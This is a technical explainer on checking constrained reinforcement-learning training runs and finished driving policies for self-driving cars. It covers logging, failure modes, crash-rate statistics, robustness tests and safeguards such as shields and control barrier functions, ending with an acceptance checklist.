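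The same idea applies to deciding whether to adopt an update at all. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) accepts a new policy only when the data support an improvement at a chosen confidence level. The paper tests levels of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90. Higher levels led to fewer updates but steadier improvement, because the car had to collect more data before each change.

In *Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) applied the approach to road driving and demonstrated it on a vehicle at the 2022 Beijing Winter Olympics. They report that their method, which uses data collected while driving, matched or outperformed the car's default policy at every stage of learning.

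A confidence test, like the monotonic-improvement argument, aims to prevent a policy from performing worse than the default, but it does not enforce a limit on harm. A policy that matches an unsafe default is still unsafe, and if the comparison uses total reward, the reward for faster driving can offset the penalty for more crashes. The value networks may also give similar but wrong estimates, especially for rare situations missing from all their data.

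### What developers disclose

Announcements of commercial driving models give little detail on how reinforcement learning enforces safety. NVIDIA describes Alpamayo 2 Super, an open driving model with 34 billion parameters, as "post-trained with reinforcement learning". The company offers the model for commercial use and has released AlpaGym, an open-source framework for training driving models in simulation.

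That description would fit CPO, PPO-Lagrangian or a fixed crash penalty equally well. The paper on Alpamayo-R1, an earlier model in the family, is more specific. Its method uses a KL penalty and a fixed weight on collisions, but no cost limit. The published claim about the car at the Winter Olympics, that it does at least as well as its default policy, does not set a limit on harm either.

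## Checking a training run and the finished policy

A policy trained under a cost limit can still exceed it, as the fine-tuned models in the previous section did. Deciding whether to accept a training run therefore requires a record of the updates and a separate test of the finished policy. If no crash is acceptable, the car also needs safeguards that work even when the policy is wrong.

### What to record during training

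Before the main run, it helps to train one policy to minimise cost alone, because if even that policy exceeds the limit, no constrained method is likely to meet it. In *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization*, Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2021) found that a cost-only policy exceeded the limit on one of their 12 simulated tasks, the harder version of a course where a point robot steers to a goal. They attributed every method's poor safety there to the task itself.

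During the main run, the program should log these quantities at every update:

| Quantity | What to log | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| True cost | Undiscounted cost per trip, without any safety margin, for each type of harm | Above the limit, or one harm rising as another falls |
| Progress | Return and share of trips completed | Falling together with cost |
| Predicted cost | The surrogate's predicted change and the change in the next batch | Cost often rises after a predicted fall |
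| KL divergence | Average and largest value after the update | Average above δ, or a few states with very large changes |
| Line search | Number of times it shortened or rejected a step | Frequent rejections, which leave the policy unchanged |
| Recovery steps | Share of updates and longest unbroken run | A long run with no fall in cost |
| Multipliers | ν and λ | ν stuck at zero while cost is over the limit, or a sharp rise in λ |

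In CPO, a rise in λ can be an early sign that recovery steps are about to begin. In the two-weight example from "Computing a constrained update", λ is 5.8 when the policy is 0.1 over the limit and 16 when it is 0.19 over. Recovery steps begin at 0.2 over.

One batch gives a noisy estimate of cost, so the program should also pause training at intervals and run several hundred trips with the policy frozen.

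Each random seed needs its own log. Suppose five seeds end with costs of 10, 12, 11, 13 and 74 under a limit of 25. The average is 24, which meets the limit, but one of the five policies has almost three times the permitted cost.

### What common failures look like

**The car stops moving to avoid cost.** The cost curve looks excellent, so this failure shows up only in the progress log. Sikchi and colleagues tested CPO on four tasks with a four-legged robot. They found hardly any unsafe policies during training, but CPO's final return was at most 1.4% of what PPO reached without a cost limit.

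An overly cautious driving policy can still crash. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) ran 2,000 overtaking trips per method in the driving simulator SMARTS. With TQC-ORAC, the car failed to reach its goal within 60 seconds on 887 trips and collided on 97. With their own method, COX-Q, it collided on 99 trips and never ran out of time. Among trips that ended within the time limit, the collision rate was 8.7% for TQC-ORAC and 5.0% for COX-Q.

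**Recovery steps repeat.** On a task where a simulated car steers to a goal, 89% of the policies CPO produced during training were unsafe, and its final return was 8% of PPO's. Sikchi and colleagues concluded that CPO relied mostly on recovery steps, rather than its constrained update, to stay near the limit.

The log helps to find the cause. If cost falls at every recovery step but only slowly, the update size may be too small. If the surrogate predicts a fall that does not appear in the next batch, the cost gradient is probably wrong. If the predicted falls are close to zero, the cost may be as low as training can get it. Wagner and colleagues showed that recovery may never end when the cost limit is zero.

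**The cost cycles around the limit.** Milosevic and colleagues describe this as a failure of Lagrangian methods and ordinary trust regions. A cost that swings evenly between 15 and 35 averages 25, so the run appears to meet a limit of 25, but about half of its saved policies exceed it. Whether the last policy is safe then depends on when training stopped. Unlike random noise, a real cycle has a regular period, and the multiplier or the recovery steps rise and fall with the cost.

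**One harm replaces another.** When Li and colleagues penalised collisions more than leaving the road, the car learned to drive off the road to take the lower penalty. They settled on the same penalty for both. Logging each type of harm separately reveals this substitution, which a single total can hide.

### Cost estimates that are too low

The network that estimates future cost can be wrong even when the log of measured costs is correct. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared the network's estimates with true values for CPO and for a Lagrangian method with PID control. It calculated the true values by averaging the discounted cost of 1,000 episodes under the current policy. Both methods consistently and significantly underestimated cost during training in several environments.

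Gao and colleagues attribute the bias to minimising over noisy estimates. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 1, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.5 too high or 0.5 too low. The lower of the two estimates is 0.5 in three cases out of four and 1.5 in the fourth, so it averages 0.75. If a method always takes the lower estimate and uses it to compute the estimate for the preceding state, it repeats the error at every step. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.25 per step can add up to about 25, as large as the cost limit in their experiments.

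This explanation fits methods that pick the lowest-cost action better than it fits CPO, which changes its policy gradually and calculates the excess over the limit from measured trips. In CPO, an error of the same size in every state also largely cancels out of the advantages. Uneven errors do more damage. For example, if careful driving has a true future cost of 2 and tailgating 10, but the network estimates 2 and 4, the estimated extra cost of tailgating is 2 instead of 8.

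Li and colleagues found the same bias in robot navigation tasks, where costs are rare. Early in training, the cost estimates were too low while the policies exceeded their limits. The researchers concluded that the bias was a bigger obstacle on those tasks than how the robot explored. Crashes are rarer still, so the bias is likely to affect a driving policy at least as much.

Gao and colleagues' remedy, MICE, stores recent unsafe states and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them, adjusting its size according to the measured error. In tests with six seeds, 10 million training steps and a limit of 25, MICE reduced violations and kept returns similar to the original methods' returns. Adding a fixed amount was less reliable, and adding 5 led to more frequent violations than adding 3. Using the higher of two cost networks' estimates reduced the bias but did not remove it.

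MICE needs examples of unsafe states, which are expensive to collect with a real car. Gao and colleagues suggest using recorded data instead.

Checking for the bias is simpler than correcting it. At each pause in training, the program can compare the network's estimates with the discounted costs that the car then incurs, separately for ordinary and dangerous starting states. If the network estimates an average of 18 but the measured average is 26, above the limit of 25, the run needs correcting even if its other curves look good.

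### How many trips without a crash are enough

A finished policy needs a fresh test with no further learning. If it crashes with probability p on each trip, and the trips are independent, the chance of no crash in n trips is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the crash rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

A limit of crashes on 1% of trips requires about 300 test trips without a crash, and a limit of 0.01% requires about 30,000. A policy can also pass with a few crashes if the test is longer.

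| Crashes in the test | Upper bound | Trips needed for a 1% limit | Trips needed for a 0.01% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 470 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 780 | 78,000 |

The shortest test rejects many good policies. A policy with a true crash rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of completing 300 trips without a crash, and even one with a rate of 0.1% fails about a quarter of the time. A policy that is only slightly better than the limit is more likely to pass a longer test that allows some crashes.

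The tester must fix the length of the test in advance. Suppose a policy passes if it completes 300 trips without a crash, but after one crash the tester extends the test to 474 trips and accepts the policy if it doesn't crash again. A policy that crashes on exactly 1% of trips now passes 7.5% of the time instead of 4.9%. Testing several policies increases the chance of a pass even more. If ten policies with that crash rate each take the original 300-trip test, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The tester should therefore test the chosen policy again on new trips.

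In 2,000 test trips through an intersection without traffic lights, a car driven by a COX-Q policy collided 12 times and left the road twice, a combined rate of 0.7%. The 95% upper bound is 1.09%, so the policy narrowly fails a 1% limit on both harms together, but it narrowly passes on collisions alone, where the bound is 0.97%. Li and colleagues had trained it under a much stricter limit, equivalent to about one such event in 1,000 trips. They trained each driving policy only once, so the 2,000 trips measure the safety of this policy but not of one from another training run.

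If the limit applies to average cost, the tester needs the mean and its standard error. Suppose the limit is 25, the measured mean is 22 and the standard deviation of cost across trips is 30. With 100 trips, the one-sided 95% upper bound is 22 + 1.645 × 30/√100 = 26.9, and the policy fails. With 400 trips and the same mean, the bound is 24.5, and it passes. This normal approximation is unreliable when a few rare crashes account for most of the cost.

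Such a test with one car would take too long to show that a crash rate is acceptable on real roads. To support a limit of one crash per million kilometres, the car would have to drive 3 million kilometres without a crash, which would take nearly seven years of continuous driving at 50 km/h.

### Testing under the conditions of use

The 3/n rule applies only to conditions like those of the test. Three hundred dry trips give no bound on the crash rate in rain. If a tenth of trips in normal use are rainy, 300 randomly chosen trips will include about 30 in rain. If none of those 30 ends in a crash, the bound for rain alone is about 10%. Showing that the policy meets a 1% limit in rain takes 300 rainy trips without a crash.

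Trips also have to be independent. If the tester drives 15 trips on each of 20 maps, and the policy either always or never crashes on a given map, the test contains only 20 independent results. The bound is then 14% instead of 1%.

The tested system must be the one that will drive. Many developers train a policy that samples its steering angle from a distribution but deploy one that always uses the mean, and the two can have different crash rates. The system also needs a new test after a further training update, a change of camera or an increase in control delay.

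### Tests with disturbed observations

Sensor errors can make a constrained policy unsafe. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) showed that even optimal solutions to constrained problems are vulnerable to deliberate changes in what the policy observes. One likely reason is that a policy right at its constraint limit has no margin for error.

*TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compares the effects on simple simulated robots of random noise and an attack that builds up over successive steps, meant to raise cost and lower reward. The table shows average costs over 50 episodes and 10 seeds. All columns except the last are for PPO-Lagrangian with PID control.

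| Task | Undisturbed | Random noise | Attack | Attack, after TCRL training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circling | 7.8 | 7.2 | 75.4 | 3.8 |
| Ball, running | 4.6 | 5.2 | 241.5 | 1.6 |
| Car, circling | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Car, running | 0.0 | 54.5 | 30.8 | 0.2 |

Random noise had little effect in three of the four tasks, so a policy can pass a noise test and still be very vulnerable to attack. In the fourth, random noise did more harm than the attack intended as the worst case, so it is worth testing several kinds of disturbance. Training against one attack gives limited protection against others. In the running-ball task, a policy trained against a simpler attack had a cost of 4.6 under that attack and 29.3 under the one that builds up over time.

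A driving policy that completes every trip in undisturbed tests can still fail often when it is disturbed. In *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026), PPO and the paper's proposed method, CARRL, completed every trip when there was no disturbance. Under the strongest disturbance, CARRL succeeded on 61.3% of trips, and the best of the other methods, a Lagrangian one, succeeded on 38.7%.

*Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes training a driving policy with two limits, one on collision risk and one on how much a disturbance to its observations may change its action. Under the second limit, a disturbance might change braking from 5 to 6 metres per second squared, but should not turn braking into acceleration.

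Attacks reveal possible failures but don't measure how often those failures will happen, so their results should be kept separate from the estimated crash rate and have their own pass mark.

### Action limits built into the vehicle model

If no crash is acceptable, testing alone is not enough, because the 95% upper bound on the crash rate is still about 3/n after n trials without a crash. Safeguards can rule out some dangerous actions if their assumptions about the car and its surroundings hold.

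The simplest safeguard restricts the actions available to the policy. *Comfort by Construction* (Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues, 2026) limits acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, using only a basic vehicle model with the car's speed, steering angle and wheelbase. In that model, sideways acceleration is v² tan(steering angle)/wheelbase, where v is speed, so the permitted angle shrinks quickly as speed rises. For a wheelbase of 2.7 metres and a sideways acceleration limit of 3 metres per second squared, the largest angle is 9.5 degrees at 25 km/h, 2.4 degrees at 50 km/h and 0.6 degrees at 100 km/h.

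Cutting off commands at the limit makes many of them identical at high speed, which leaves the policy with little fine control. Rothenhäusler and colleagues instead spread the same 91 combinations of acceleration and steering rate over the permitted range at every step. The policy also receives the current range and its previous action. They trained each version with PPO on 80,000 recorded traffic scenes, using three seeds, and tested it on 10,000 others.

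| Action limits | Goal reached | Collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 0.48% | 0.25% |
| Extremes of human driving | 96.9% | 1.65% | 0.71% |
| Normal driving | 92.7% | 2.27% | 1.15% |

Training under realistic driving limits more than tripled collisions. The unrestricted policy had avoided many of them through abrupt manoeuvres, and it exceeded the limits of even aggressive human driving on over a quarter of its steps. Its collision rate of 0.48% was therefore low partly because the simulator allowed such driving. A designer who accepted a collision rate of up to 1% would have approved this policy and rejected the one trained under realistic limits.

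Spreading the actions was only slightly better than cutting them off, but under the normal-driving limits it led to slightly more collisions (2.27% against 2.12%). Action limits keep the car's movements realistic, but they do not prevent crashes. Limits that are too tight can also rule out emergency braking.

### Shields and backup controllers

A *shield* checks each action before the car carries it out and replaces any that would break a safety rule. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) compares what such methods require. A shield needs either a formal safety rule and a model of the system, or a monitor and a certified backup controller. Developers can add a shield after training or use it during training. A *predictive safety filter* changes the proposed action by solving a planning problem at every step, so it needs a model that predicts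 the car's movement.

Suppose a policy proposes to pull out and overtake. The shield predicts where the car will be after the next action and checks whether the backup controller could still brake and return safely to its lane. If so, it allows the action; otherwise, the backup controller takes over. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) reviews three methods of this kind, using highway overtaking as an example, and compares the situations in which each allows the policy's action.

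The check is only as reliable as its predictions of other traffic, and a very cautious shield can keep the car from moving. Malaniya and colleagues' own method instead switches to a fallback controller that reliably reaches the destination, but it does not prevent collisions on the way.

### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* h measures how far the car is from danger. It is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. The safeguard allows an action only if

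h(next state) ≥ (1 − κ) h(present state),

where κ is between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.1, the car may use up at most a tenth of its remaining margin at each step.

For a car approaching a parked lorry, h can be the gap minus the stopping distance and a 2-metre reserve. At 50 km/h, with brakes that can slow the car by 6 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 16.1 metres. At ten steps a second, the rule requires the following:

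| Gap to the lorry | Margin h | Least braking allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 21.9 m | none |
| 28.1 m | 10 m | 1.7 m/s² |
| 23.1 m | 5 m | 3.8 m/s² |
| 18.1 m | 0 m | 6 m/s² |

The designer has to know how the car responds to its controls, how well it brakes and where the obstacles are. If a wet road limits braking to 4 metres per second squared, a car that begins full braking at the boundary will hit the lorry at about 25 km/h.

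With several vehicles, a car that satisfies a safety rule now may have no permitted action a moment later. A safeguard is *recursively feasible* if it prevents this. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) uses barrier functions with this property for vehicles that learn together. *Beyond Safety Filtering* (2026) uses barrier functions to guide the training of connected vehicles, so that the policy itself learns from the safety margin.

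### Reachability checks

A *reachability* analysis calculates the states from which the car can stay safe under any disturbance within set limits. It needs a model of the car and limits for disturbances such as wind, tyre grip and the movements of other road users. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) applies the same idea to actions, counting one as safe only if some policy could keep the system within its constraints at every later step.

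The computation required grows quickly. A grid with 100 values for each of six quantities, such as positions and speeds, has a trillion cells. Designers therefore often use simplified models or conservative approximations, which may forbid safe actions.

### Training with a safeguard switched on

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* describes two ways to train with a safeguard that corrects actions. The safeguard can be part of the environment, so that the policy proposes unsafe actions and learns from the results of the corrected ones. Alternatively, it can be part of the policy, which then gives unsafe actions zero probability.

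If CPO trains with a safeguard as part of the environment, the program must record the action the policy proposed. The surrogate compares the old and new probabilities of that action, so recording the corrected action would distort the update. A good safeguard also prevents the crashes CPO would learn from, so the measured cost can stay at zero and the limit can have no effect. Adding a cost for each intervention restores the missing cost signal and discourages the policy from relying on the safeguard.

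Acceptance tests should include the safeguard if the car will use it. A second test in simulation with the safeguard switched off shows how much the car depends on it.

### Checklist for accepting or rejecting a run

Before training:

1. Set a limit for each type of harm, a minimum share of completed trips, and the length of the final test.
2. Train on cost alone to check that the limit is achievable.

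During training, for every seed:

3. Log true cost, progress, KL divergence, line-search rejections, recovery steps and multipliers.
4. Compare the surrogate's predictions with the next batch, and the cost network's estimates with measured discounted costs.
5. Stop and investigate if the car stops moving, recovery steps continue without lowering cost, cost cycles around the limit, or cost estimates stay too low.

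For the finished policy:

6. Freeze the policy and test it exactly as the car will use it, with realistic action limits.
7. Draw independent trips from the conditions of use, with enough trips in each important condition.
8. Accept only if the 95% upper bound is below the limit. With no crashes, this takes about 300 trips for 1% and 30,000 for 0.01%.
9. If several policies were candidates, test the chosen one again on new trips.
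10. Test several kinds of sensor disturbance, and report the results separately.

If no crash is acceptable:

11. Add a shield, barrier function or reachability check, and write down its assumptions about brakes, grip, sensors and other road users.
12. Test the safeguard where those assumptions are weakest, and log every intervention.
13. Repeat the tests after any change to the policy, the car or the conditions of use.
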